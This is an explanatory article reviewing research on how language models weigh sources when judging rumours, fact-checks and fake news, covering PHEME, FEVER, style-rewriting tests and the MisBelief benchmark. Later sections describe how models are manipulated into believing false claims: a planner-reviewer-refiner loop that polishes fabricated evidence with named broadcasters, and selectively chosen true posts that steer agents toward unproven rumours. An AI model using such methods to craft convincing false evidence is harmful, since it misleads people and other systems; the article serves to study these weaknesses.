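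Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that named a source. Some sources were trustworthy, as in "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…", and some were not, as in "According to the lady next door, the water…". The speaker had not witnessed the event in either case, but people were readier to state it as fact, using -DI, when the source was trustworthy. They used -DI in 48.5% of their answers after trustworthy sources and in 36.5% after untrustworthy ones, while -mIş rose from 23.1% to 33.9%. The remaining answers used neither.

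Ten language models then completed 200 such sentences in three formats: filling the gap freely, filling it with a past-tense verb, or choosing between two given forms. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the models do not reliably reproduce the human pattern. Effects changed size or direction with the format, and in the two-way choice no single model's effect was statistically significant after correction for testing several models. The models' choices matched the expected suffix only about 50% to 58% of the time.

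Those figures make the models look worse than they were, because people would not have scored much better. Among answers with one of the two suffixes, people used -DI 68% of the time after good sources and 52% after poor ones, which gives them a score of 58% under the same rule. In the two-way choice, a Turkish version of Google's Gemma 2 shifted by the same 16 points, from 60% to 44%, although the effect is harder to establish from a model's 200 answers than from 3,000 answers by 75 people. Gemma 2's shift was much smaller in the other two formats, but the larger Gemma 3 shifted in the same direction as people by 10 to 13 points in all three.

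Most of the other models responded weakly or inconsistently to the source, and some favoured one suffix. In the two-way choice, one model picked -mIş for all 200 sentences, and another picked -DI for at least 98% of them, whether the news came from the municipality or a neighbour.

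## What do rumour datasets show?

The Massey Hall tweet is one of several thousand that journalists labelled for the PHEME dataset. Such datasets let researchers measure how often a model recognises a rumour, and how often confident, sourced posts belong to stories that turn out to be false.

### How journalists labelled the tweets

Zubiaga and colleagues collected tweets about nine events in 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news, including a shooting at Canada's parliament, the siege of a café in Sydney and the crash of a Germanwings plane. The other four were individual stories the team picked out as rumours from the start: that Prince would play in Toronto, that a museum in Bern would accept an art collection kept by the son of a Nazi-era art dealer, that Vladimir Putin was ill or dead, and that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola.

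Journalists on the team looked through the most retweeted posts on a timeline and their replies once it was clear what had happened. They labelled 2,695 of 7,507 tweets as rumours and sorted those into 250 stories.

The journalists therefore knew much more than the text of each tweet. Liu and colleagues reproduce several tweets about the Ottawa shooting. In one, Ottawa police confirm a shooting at the War Memorial, and in another they say that no incident occurred near the Rideau Centre, a shopping mall. Both tweets name the same source and sound equally sure, but only the one about the mall is labelled a rumour. A careful reader could at least infer from its opening words, "Contrary to earlier reports", that people had been saying something else.

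Other pairs contain no such hint. "#Ottawa City Hall is currently in lock-down" is labelled a non-rumour, while "We are in full lock down until further notice from Ottawa Police" is labelled a rumour. It is hard to see how anyone could work out the labels from the wording.

Zubiaga and colleagues then took a random sample of 330 rumour conversations, each made up of a tweet and its replies. Of these, 159 were about stories that proved true, 68 about stories that proved false, and 103 about stories that nobody had settled. Crowd workers annotated the sample's 4,842 tweets for support (whether the author backed or denied the story), certainty (how sure the author sounded) and evidentiality (what kind of evidence the author gave, such as a link, a picture, first-hand experience or a quotation). Quoting a person or organisation that readers could contact was a separate category from quoting an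 unverifiable source, as in "my friend said that".

The annotations are fairly rough. Individual workers agreed with the majority 62.3% of the time, and they agreed more often on tweets that started conversations than on replies.

### Confident, sourced and still unverified

Confidence and evidence were not more common in conversations about true stories, so they weren't good signs of truth. The table gives median shares for the period before anyone had settled the story.

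| | Stories that proved true | Stories that proved false |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that sounded certain | 57.5% | 61.8% |
| Tweets that gave evidence | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gaps are small, and Zubiaga and colleagues describe the figures for evidence as very similar. After a false story had been debunked, the share of tweets with evidence fell to 66.7%, so tweets were most likely to include evidence while the story was still unresolved.

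These figures show that a reader could not have picked out the true stories by looking for conversations where many people sounded confident and posted links. They don't show that evidence is worthless, because they count every kind of evidence, including links posted to argue against a false story, and they don't compare tweets that quote a named source with tweets that quote nobody.

The results for news organisations bear more directly on the Massey Hall case. Zubiaga and colleagues ranked users by the ratio of their followers to the accounts they followed. Of the 42 users with a ratio of at least 10,000, 38 were news organisations. Users near the top of the ranking tended to sound certain, quote an outside source and support the rumour, whether or not it later proved true. Users near the bottom were more likely to deny rumours and sound unsure, and often gave no evidence.

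Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that news organisations try to post well-grounded statements but often include unverified information that starts false rumours. They suggest that competition pushes journalists to publish before checking. Quoting somebody is then "a minimum threshold" for looking professional. The model's reasoning in the Massey Hall case was that a broadcaster would have checked with its source before publishing, which is a risky assumption in breaking news.

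False rumours can also take a long time to disprove. The median true rumour was settled in about two hours, while the median false one took more than 14.

Of the sampled conversations about rumours that were eventually settled, 70% were about true rumours, so an account that backed every rumour would have been right more often than wrong. These findings therefore don't mean that news organisations did worse than other users.

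### "Rumour" does not mean "false"

The Prince story was false, so the Massey Hall tweet was accurate, but it still carries the label "rumour", which the journalists gave to 237 of the 241 Prince tweets.

PHEME contains more true rumours than false ones. *All-in-one* (2018), which released the version of the dataset that Liu and colleagues used, notes that "true" is the most common label among its rumours. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) counts 1,067 conversations about true rumours, 639 about false ones and 704 about unverified ones.

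Labelling PHEME tweets as rumours or non-rumours therefore tests whether a model can recognise a story that was in doubt. A model that treated "rumour" as meaning "false" would mislabel many tweets even if it had all the facts right. A model can also answer "non-rumour" without accepting a false claim. The Massey Hall model, for example, correctly treated the 
claim that Prince was playing as false.

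The other rumours the team had picked out from the start ended in different ways. The museum in Bern accepted the art collection, but Essien denied having Ebola, and Putin spoke in public again after ten days and denied having been ill. Liu and colleagues trained their models on the five breaking-news events and tested them on the four events the team had chosen for a particular rumour.

### How Liu and colleagues built their system

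The system, RAAR, is meant to judge texts about subjects it has not seen in training. For each text, it first retrieves six labelled examples from other subjects and adds them to the prompt. Two are similar to the text in sentiment, two in meaning and two in writing style.

To produce training material, Liu and colleagues had one language-model agent analyse each of these three aspects and another agent combine the results into an answer. If the answer was wrong, the agents tried again. The researchers then trained two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to imitate the resulting reasoning. Finally, they trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for giving the correct label in the correct format.

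Liu and colleagues chose the four test events mainly because existing models did badly on them. They ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model on all nine events and calculated F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. The two models' average score was between 0.541 and 0.637 on the breaking-news events, 0.497 on Putin, 0.368 on the art collection, 0.238 on Ebola and 0.235 on Prince. DeepSeek's own score on Prince was 0.076. Almost every Prince tweet is a rumour, so DeepSeek must have missed more than nine in ten of the rumours to score that low.

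The test set has 430 rumours and 193 non-rumours. Tweets about Prince may make up more than half of the rumours, so a model's score depends heavily on how it classifies tweets about one rumoured concert that was never scheduled. The scores below also understate how well models do on PHEME as a whole because of the events chosen. This is especially true for GPT-4.1, which was used to help select the tweets it later got wrong.

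### What guessing would score

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor measure of performance when one label is much more common. A program that labelled every tweet "rumour" would be right on 430 of the 623 tweets, an accuracy of 0.690.

Macro F1 partly corrects for this. For each label, F1 combines the share of real cases that the program found with the share of its answers under that label that were right. Macro F1 is the average over the two labels. The program that always answers "rumour" gets

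F1 for rumours = 2 × 430 / (2 × 430 + 193) ≈ 0.817

F1 for non-rumours = 0

macro F1 = (0.817 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.408

Labelling each tweet by coin toss would score higher on this measure, about 0.48, because it would correctly identify half of the non-rumours. The last two columns of the table follow from the published scores and the size of the test set.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Rumours found | Non-rumours found |
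|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rumour" | 0.690 | 0.408 | 100% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 0.500 | 0.48 | 50% | 50% |
| 8B variant that misjudged the Massey Hall tweet | 0.554 | 0.545 | 50% | 67% |
| Full RAAR system, 8B | 0.536 | 0.528 | 49% | 65% |
| Full RAAR system, 14B | 0.541 | 0.535 | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.579 | 0.524 | 67% | 38% |

All four models did only slightly better than a coin toss on macro F1, and none came near the accuracy of always answering "rumour". An older system, MetaAdapt, had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 0.692, which it reached by correctly identifying 99% of the rumours but only about 2% of the non-rumours.

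The models also made different kinds of mistakes. The three RAAR models missed about half of the rumours, the kind of mistake made with the Massey Hall tweet. GPT-4.1 more often called a non-rumour a rumour. The explanation that models are too trusting therefore fits some of these models better than others.

The model that misjudged the Massey Hall tweet was "Reason_zs", an ablation, or version of the system with one part removed, in this case the retrieved examples. On PHEME it scored above both full systems, although the accuracy gap between it and the full 8B system is only 11 tweets. More examples seem to have made performance worse, with macro F1 falling from 0.545 with no examples to 0.539 with three, 0.528 with six and 0.510 with twelve. Examples helped on the study's other two datasets, so the problem may be that tweets about shootings and sieges are a poor guide to tweets about a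 concert.

Liu and colleagues report a large gain over the original, untrained Qwen3-8B, which they score at 0.571 for accuracy and 0.358 for macro F1. That comparison is doubtful because they also report that the model found an average of 36.1% of the cases under each label. With only two labels, this would limit its accuracy to about 0.50, below the reported 0.571. The most likely explanation is that they included a third category in the average, for answers that gave neither label. Averaging over the two real labels would give a macro F1 of 0.537, about the same as the trained models.

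### Does a bigger model do better?

Both full systems correctly labelled the Massey Hall tweet a rumour. Liu and colleagues take the case as evidence that larger models are better at pragmatic reasoning, because the 14B model recognised that a denial presupposes an existing rumour. The case can't establish this.

The prompts for the models that answered correctly included two denials from official sources, the one from Ottawa police and another from the general manager of the Rideau Centre, both labelled "rumour". The prompt for the model that answered incorrectly included no examples. The full 8B system is the same size as the failing model, so size does not explain the difference between them. Its output explicitly used the labelled denials. It described the police denial as a rumour "even though it's a denial" and sensibly treated this as a reason to think the Prince denial might be one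 too.

The 14B model wrote that rumours often involve denying claims already circulating, and that somebody must have been expecting a show, which is the right inference. But it also counted the official-sounding source as a sign of a rumour, writing that "Security at Massey Hall tells CP24" resembled the way rumours "often get attributed to official sources to lend credibility". The failing model had treated the same words as a sign of verification. Neither use is sound, because many rumours and many confirmed reports name a source. A model that learned to treat official sources as a sign of rumour would have answered correctly here but wrongly on the tweet in which Ottawa police confirm the shooting at the War Memorial.

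The overall scores on this dataset don't show a benefit from size either. Going from eight to 14 billion parameters raised the full system's macro F1 by 0.007. Among the untrained Qwen3 models, accuracy fell slightly with size, from 0.571 at eight billion parameters to 0.567 at 14 billion and 0.560 at 32 billion. Size may have an effect that is too small to detect in 623 tweets, but one transcript from each model isn't enough to show it.

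### A missing source and a ridiculous one

The 14B system also made mistakes. One tweet gave a "quick reminder that Prince is seemingly playing" at Massey Hall that night and said there were no more details. The system labelled it "non-rumour", although the tweet names no source and the show never happened.

Liu and colleagues blame the confident, announcement-like style and the lack of words such as "might" or "possibly". Their explanation is only partly convincing, because the post does contain a hedge, "seemingly". That word may have had no effect on the model's answer, or "quick reminder" may have outweighed it, since people usually remind each other of things that are already settled. The retrieved examples may also have contributed, since two of them reported police confirmation of an event and were labelled "non-rumour".

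The 14B system also made the opposite mistake. In a tweet with the hashtag "putindead", a user claimed to have heard "from a good source" that Putin had died after "riding a weasel on the back of a woodpecker". The journalists labelled this a non-rumour because nobody was meant to believe it, but the system classified it as a rumour. Liu and colleagues suggest that it treated the "good source" and the report of a death as literal claims rather than as parts of a joke.

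If they are right, a source pushed the model towards "rumour" here, whereas in the Massey Hall case a source pushed a smaller model towards "non-rumour". This could be reasonable, because "a good source" is vaguer than "Security at Massey Hall". But the difference means that trust in sources can't fully describe the models' behaviour on PHEME. The "seemingly playing" tweet cited no source. DeepSeek missed nearly all of the Prince rumours, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of them cited an official.

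Many of these cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt did not define "rumour". The prompt for the study's conspiracy dataset, by contrast, carefully defined all three of its labels. A model that interprets "rumour" as malicious gossip would label most tweets about a concert "non-rumour", whatever their source.

### What written reasoning can show

What a model writes before its answer may not be what caused the answer, so these mistakes may be harder to explain than they look from the transcripts. A model might favour "non-rumour" because of a pattern it picked up from thousands of training tweets, then write about CP24's reputation because that is how people usually defend such an answer. The transcript would look the same if CP24's reputation had caused the answer.

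Some of the reasoning that Liu and colleagues' models learned to imitate was written to reach a known answer, which is a reason for caution. When the agents failed to reach the correct label after three rounds, they received hints that steered them to it. A language model then rewrote the whole search as a more "human-like" train of thought. Reinforcement learning didn't correct for this, because a model earned the same reward for a correct label whether its reasoning was good or bad.

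The Massey Hall transcript is full of phrases such as "Hold on, though" and "Wait, but", which sound like reconsideration. If the failing variant learned from the same kind of rewritten text, as its style suggests, the phrases may show only that it had learned to write this way.

The transcripts are still useful because they show the justification the model offers. A user who reads "That's verification right there" may be misled even if that justification had no effect on the label. But the transcripts can't establish how much the named source or the flat "NO" affected the label.

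### Other tests on rumour data

*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) reports that, without carefully designed prompts, language models recognised 15.54% of the rumours and 83.20% of the non-rumours in PHEME's Charlie Hebdo tweets. They therefore labelled 16.80% of the non-rumours as rumours, a slightly higher rate than for the actual rumours. The models were strongly biased towards answering "non-rumour" and showed no apparent ability to tell the two apart.

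Models that score poorly on single tweets can probably do better when they see more of the conversation. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) pairs a language model with a small program that decides when enough posts have arrived to make a judgement. On PHEME, even smaller models such as Mistral beat every existing method for detecting rumours early, though those methods were easier to beat because they had few labelled examples to learn from.

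Researchers ran RumourEval, a shared test that grew out of PHEME, on tweets in 2017 and on both tweets and Reddit posts in 2019. Systems had to predict whether a rumour was true or false and give a confidence score, which was to be zero if they couldn't verify the rumour. In a separate task, they classified each reply as supporting, denying, questioning or only commenting on the rumour.

Shehata, Cohen and Clarke (2024), in *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models*, gave the 2017 test to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. When GPT-4 had to choose between "true" and "false" without any examples, it got 20 of the 28 test rumours right (a score of 0.714). Always giving the most common answer would get 16 right (0.571). When "unverified" became a third option, GPT-4's score fell to 0.393, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell only from 0.679 to 0.643.

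In another version, the models first classified each rumour as verified or unverified, and only then judged whether it was true. Most of the answers were "unverified", even for rumours that had been shown to be false, and the problem was worse in GPT-4. This is nearly the reverse of the Massey Hall error, because the models tended to treat even checked rumours as unchecked.

"Unverified" is also a more defensible answer than its score suggests. In an example prompt that Shehata and colleagues print, it means that the tweet "cannot be verified from data sources", and the models had no sources to consult, only the tweet and whatever they had learned in training. If journalists later found that a rumour was false, then "false" is the right answer about the rumour, but "unverified" may well have been the right answer about what GPT-4 could check. With only 28 rumours, neither the gain nor the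 drop is very precise, but the contrast suggests that models can more readily label a claim as doubtful when the prompt includes a label for doubt.

An earlier method, from a different team than RAAR's, instead encouraged a model to rely on credibility cues. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) used "rumour" to mean fake news. They asked GPT-3.5 to verify the credibility of a story about a 47-vehicle pile-up on a Chinese expressway, and it replied that it couldn't. When they told it to estimate credibility from "the writing style and the commonsense knowledge", it answered "Real", citing the exact time, the location and the number of casualties. It also said that the report read like typical news about an accident.

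The second answer counts as an improvement because the story was real. But the model had no more evidence about the crash than before, and anyone inventing a crash could have included a time and a casualty count. In the examples the team reviewed, the model tended to answer "real" when the writing was formal or richly detailed, and "fake" when it was informal or lacked detail.

The complete method, which also looked for objections in readers' comments, was 94.0% accurate on Twitter posts and 98.1% accurate on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. Dropping the instruction about style and common sense lowered these figures only to 92.6% and 96.9%. Dropping the instruction to look for rebuttals in the comments lowered accuracy more. That makes sense, because a reader who objects may know something about the event that the author left out, which the post's style can't reveal. The high scores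 also depend on the data, which contained only stories that others had already confirmed or debunked, unlike most breaking news.

Models can accept an unproven rumour even when every post they read is true, so checking each post separately would not be enough. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours, using true posts chosen to suggest each rumour without establishing it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, posts about the Charlie Hebdo attack placed a police officer at the scene near the start and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had been the first victim. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed the same evidence.

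PHEME labels these targets "rumour", so some of them may have been true, but the models were wrong to treat them as established. Every post could have passed a check, because the models had put the unsupported claim together themselves.

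## What do fact-checking and fake-news datasets show?

Whereas PHEME's labels record whether a story was in doubt, fact-checking and fake-news datasets are meant to record whether a text is true. They should therefore show more directly whether models mistake credible-looking text for checked text, but how much they show depends on what the model receives besides the text.

### What counts as a right answer

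FEVER is a large set of short claims based on Wikipedia. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) explains that a system receives a claim, looks for relevant Wikipedia sentences, and decides whether the claim is true, false or unverifiable. Accuracy measures only whether the decision is correct. The stricter "FEVER score" also requires the system to find a complete set of the relevant sentences.

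*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) treats veracity in tasks like FEVER as agreement with a source that researchers chose to trust. The survey therefore often uses the labels "supported" and "refuted" instead of "true" and "false". FEVER's labels are based on Wikipedia, so they are wrong wherever Wikipedia is wrong.

LIAR contains 12,836 statements that professional fact-checkers rated on a six-step scale of truthfulness. The fact-checkers looked for evidence, but a model gets only the statement and some details about it, such as who made it. The survey gives an example from a 2020 debate, in which Donald Trump said he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found an increase of about 450,000 before the pandemic and rated the statement false. The wording doesn't show that the number is wrong, so a model without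 the real figure can only base its prediction on the speaker or the style.

Fake-news datasets label whole articles, so an article labeled fake may still contain many true sentences. Guo and colleagues note that some datasets also label articles for things other than truth, such as satire.

When a model judges a statement by its style, it may be ignoring better information or may have none. If it has none, a careful person in its position would also have to guess. A dataset can distinguish between these explanations only if the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

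### Right answers without any evidence

FEVER supplies the evidence, but early systems could do fairly well without it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The leading system, which read the evidence, scored only eight points higher.

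A model could label many of the claims correctly from their wording alone. FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" and 90% of those containing "yet to" were refuted. Knowledge of the world seemed to matter less than wording. Another claim-only model scored 57.3% with word representations that carry some such knowledge and 54.1% with random ones.

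Schuster and colleagues then wrote a test in which a claim's wording gave no clue to whether the evidence supported it. For example, they took the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence that calls him English, then added the claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" and an altered sentence that calls him American. They paired each claim with both sentences, one supporting it and one refuting it, so a system that read only the claims would score 50%. Three systems that had scored 80.8% to 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the new pairs.

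The evidence contained everything the systems needed, so missing knowledge can't explain those failures. But prior knowledge might explain some of them. Tim Roth really is English, and BERT learned from Wikipedia, so it may have relied on what it had learned rather than on the altered sentence. The test shows that the systems used the evidence poorly, but not whether they relied on wording or memory instead. Better training helped only partly. The best result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is 66.25%, about 18 points below the same system's score on ordinary FEVER claims.

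The flat "NO" in the Massey Hall tweet helped convince the model that the matter was settled, while the giveaway words in FEVER push a classifier in the opposite direction. Neither cue is reliable everywhere. *Learning from Fact-checkers* (Vo and Lee, 2019) compared 73,203 tweets that linked to fact-checking articles with the same number of other replies to the same posts. The fact-checking tweets used negations, and words of certainty such as "never", about twice as often. Vo and Lee had kept only tweets linking to articles with a clear verdict of true or false, which may have exaggerated the certainty. Still, people who have looked something up do often write "he never said that", but it is the link that lets a reader confirm it.

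The second text is even less useful in some other datasets. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that adding evidence raised a model's accuracy on FEVER from 61.50% to 88.93%. On MultiFC and on Liar-Plus, an extended version of LIAR, the same model did better with the claim alone because the accompanying text was not really evidence. A high score on those two datasets therefore can't show that a model checks claims.

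LIAR's speaker details allow another shortcut. A classifier can learn that fact-checkers often rate a certain politician's statements false, then give the next one a low rating regardless of its content. That may be a reasonable guess, but it is wrong whenever the politician's statement is true.

### Fake news in the style of CNN

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how fake-news detectors perform when fake news sounds sober and real news sounds sensational, the reverse of what people often expect. They had a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They then ran 13 detectors on the original and rewritten articles from three datasets.

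Every detector did worse on every dataset after rewriting. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for three detectors, before and after. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, for the task, but not GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

| | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Labeled Unreliable News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.40 → 76.17 | 74.05 → 71.00 | 82.12 → 52.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.61 → 42.13 | 56.30 → 39.59 | 79.97 → 59.63 |
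| Llama 2 13B | 63.15 → 33.24 | 53.54 → 25.79 | 70.97 → 32.64 |

Llama 2's scores after rewriting are lower than guessing would normally give, which suggests that the style steered it towards the wrong answer. The trained detectors still performed well on GossipCop, so the effect of style depends on the dataset as well as the model.

This design controls for missing knowledge better than LIAR does. If the rewriting kept the facts, a detector had the same relevant knowledge for both versions of a story, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. Wu and colleagues report that language models generally preserved an article's content when they changed its tone. But the rewriting changed vocabulary, structure and tone together, and may have changed how the articles named their sources. The scores also combine fake articles classified as real with real articles classified as fake, so they don't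 show which mistake became more common.

### Three stories about Jennifer Aniston

Newer models do much better on articles as published. Liu and colleagues, whose system misclassified some of the Prince tweets, also tested it on 500 celebrity articles, half of them labelled fake. Without any examples, GPT-4.1 classified 85.6% correctly, and the 14B version of their own system classified 84.2% correctly. They warn that the articles came from public websites and may have been in some models' training data. A correct answer could then come from memorized text rather than an assessment of the article.

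One article labelled fake says that Brad Pitt is "still in contact" with his ex-wife, Jennifer Aniston. It credits the news to E! Online, quotes an unnamed source on their "friendly, but limited relationship", and adds that *Us Weekly* had reported text messages between them. The 14B system accepted the article as legitimate. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the recognisable outlets, unnamed sources and neutral tone, which together resemble professional journalism.

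The system made the opposite mistake with "Jennifer Aniston Finally Pregnant At 48 Years Old?", from a site called Celeb Dirty Laundry. The dataset labels this article legitimate, but the system classified it as fake. The researchers attributed the error to the sensational headline, the question mark and the emotional phrasing.

Both diagnoses are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers did not publish the system's reasoning for these two articles or test whether a plainer headline would have changed its answer.

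The labels are also hard to interpret. The pregnancy story repeats a cover story from *Star Magazine*, and calling it legitimate doesn't mean Aniston was pregnant. The Pitt story also repeats other outlets' reports, and the researchers call it fabricated without saying which part was made up. Someone who knew nothing about the couple could easily have made both mistakes.

In a third article, labelled legitimate, Aniston tells the British broadcaster ITV not to count on a reunion of the sitcom *Friends*. The model that misjudged the Massey Hall tweet classified this article as fake. Its answer cited the cast's 2021 reunion special as a contradiction, but Aniston could easily have ruled out a reunion years before the special. Its answer also described the reliance on ITV as the only source as "a bit suspicious", although the model had accepted a local Toronto news channel as proof that somebody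 had checked the Prince story.

The 14B system correctly answered "legitimate", but its reasoning was little better. It treated the ITV interview and the release date of Aniston's next film as details that "would be hard to fake convincingly". The same argument would apply to the Pitt article, which names two outlets and includes a quotation.

### Sincere writers and true statements

Some researchers look for signs that a writer is lying, rather than checking whether the text is true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines a text as deceptive if it goes against what its author believes. By this definition, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to seem well informed is being deceptive, even though the statement is true.

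The researchers asked people to write an argument for a given statement and say whether they believed it. In later rounds, in German and English, they asked about belief both before and after the writing, in case writing the argument had changed people's opinions. They then looked for the usual supposed signs of lying, such as hedging and a lack of detail. These were almost unrelated to whether the writers believed what they wrote.

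Models that did well on older deception datasets performed close to chance on the new texts. The large language models, including the bigger ones, called most of the texts truthful. Asking them to reason step by step made them lean towards "deceptive" instead. When explaining their answers, they treated factual correctness and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty.

Relying on factual correctness means confusing belief with truth, which models also did in the belief experiments. Personal opinions are closer to a credibility cue because they make a writer sound sincere, but someone arguing for a view they reject can just as easily write "I feel strongly about this."

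Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the models may have scored near chance because such texts contain no reliable sign of deception. They attribute earlier successes largely to quirks in how researchers had collected the data, similar to the negations in FEVER. If they are right, even a model that read tone perfectly would fail, and more factual knowledge would not help.

### False evidence, revised until it convinces

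*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on false evidence that another model had improved over several drafts. Its test, MisBelief, starts from 200 genuine news articles in each of eight areas, such as health and sport. GPT-4.1 wrote three false claims from each article, one easy to recognise, one of medium difficulty and one hard, making 4,800 claims in total.

GPT-4.1 then produced the evidence in three roles. The "planner" wrote three social media comments that implied each claim was true, the "reviewer" assessed how authentic each comment looked, and the "refiner" rewrote the comment to meet the reviewer's objections. The reviewing and rewriting steps then repeated.

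One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet connections across Latin America for hours. The first comment only expressed surprise that an eclipse could do that. After one revision, it cited experts on "a major Latin American television network", and the reviewer objected that it named neither the network nor the experts. By the third revision, although no one had found a source, the comment cited a segment on Televisión Nacional de Chile featuring interviews with local astronomers. The reviewer noted that it could not verify this without seeing the segment, but said that naming a reputable broadcaster added credibility.

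Wan and colleagues asked each model to rate its belief in the claim "based on the provided evidence", from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table gives average scores for the hard claims. The last column shows how often a model scored a false claim above 3 after three revisions.

| | No evidence | First draft | Three revisions | Scored above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 74.4% |
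| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 83.2% |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 70.6% |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 | 45.0% |

Across all difficulty levels, the researchers report that belief in false claims rose by 93.0% on average. This is the average relative rise in the belief score, not the share of claims that models believed or the increase in that share. Because the scale starts at 1, a move from 1 to 2 counts as a rise of 100%. GPT-5's score for easy claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but was still below the midpoint. The last column of the table is easier to interpret because it shows the share of claims scored above 3. Without evidence, GPT-5 scored only 4.7% of the hard claims that high.

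The first drafts barely changed the models' scores, and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. The revisions had a much larger effect, and they added the kind of cue that misled the Massey Hall model. The share of evidence naming the BBC, CNN, Reuters, the *Guardian* or the *New York Times* rose from 0.8% to 26.5% after three revisions. But the evidence also more than doubled in length, included more dates and conflicted less with known facts, so the results can't show how much the named outlets contributed.

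It is also unclear how far the models were wrong to change their answers. If a national broadcaster really had interviewed astronomers about the eclipse, that would have been some evidence for the claim. Two human experts rated a sample of 200 pieces of evidence and found 89.5% of them at least moderately credible, though nobody measured how much the evidence changed people's belief in the claims. Because the test includes no true claims with genuine evidence, it also can't show whether a model accepts every well-sourced claim or distinguishes good sources from bad ones fairly well but accepts good forgeries.

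The low scores without evidence don't prove that the models knew the claims were false. The prompt still told them to judge from "the provided evidence" but supplied none, which is a reason to give almost any claim a low score. A smaller test partly avoids this problem by using 250 false claims from existing datasets, including PHEME, all of which GPT-4.1 could already identify as misinformation. After three revisions of the evidence, GPT-5 scored 42.8% of them above 3, up from 4.0%. Some of the models probably had relevant knowledge but gave the invented evidence more weight.

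Wan and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models more susceptible. They base this on one model, Qwen-turbo, which they ran with reasoning on and off and counted as two of their seven models. After three revisions, its scores were 23.1% higher with reasoning on. They suggest that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives and gives more weight to a coherent story than to its prior knowledge. That may be true of Qwen-turbo, but GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, ended with lower scores than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo.

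### How news stories support their claims

Unlike these tests, *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) labels the cues themselves. The researchers and an assistant marked each factual claim in 3,226 sentences from English-language news, along with any source used to support it. For each source, they recorded whether the writer named it and whether the writer quoted or paraphrased it.

The scheme also separates sources with a direct connection to the event (active participants, witnesses, officials and physical evidence from the scene) from those without one (experts, expert documents and earlier news reports). Unsupported factual claims were nearly twice as common as supported ones. When writers referred to a source, they named it 64% of the time and paraphrased it more often than they quoted it.

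A quotation doesn't always count as support. One sentence reports Elon Musk saying that his Starship rocket will one day land on Mars. Mor-Lan and colleagues treat this as a report of what Musk said, because the writer isn't using his authority to establish a fact.

The scheme has a separate label for the recipient of information. In the Massey Hall tweet, "Security at Massey Hall tells CP24", the guards are the source and CP24 is only the recipient. The tweet contains no claim that CP24 confirmed anything. The BBC is also the recipient in "police told the BBC".

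The researchers' best model for applying these labels reached a macro F1 of 0.73. Such a model could find the sources in an article but not determine whether to believe them, because the labels apply equally to true and false claims. For example, one sentence in the dataset says that a 2013 study found peppermint oil useful against germs in the mouth. The label "expert document" would be correct even if the study had tested the oil only in a laboratory dish and the journalist had added the claim about the mouth.

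A claim that misstates a real study is hard to catch because, as with a selective quotation, the source exists. Missci, a 2024 dataset of false health claims that cite real research, tests whether models can identify the faulty step between a paper's finding and the claim. The model is given both the finding and the claim, so not having seen the study can't explain a wrong answer.

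## What happens when only the named source changes?

The revisions in MisBelief changed too much at once to show how much the named outlets mattered. Researchers can isolate the effect of a name with a paired test, in which a model judges the same claim twice and only the named source differs.

A paired test can reveal an effect that an accuracy score does not show. Suppose a model judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones, first without a source and then with a confident named source attached to each.

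| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Named source | 80 | 60 | 60% |

The model accepts twice as many false claims when the claims come with a source. Its acceptance is also a less reliable sign that a claim is true, since 62.5% of the claims it accepted without a source were true, compared with 57% of those it accepted with one. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these changes, because the model judges 120 of the 200 claims correctly in both rounds.

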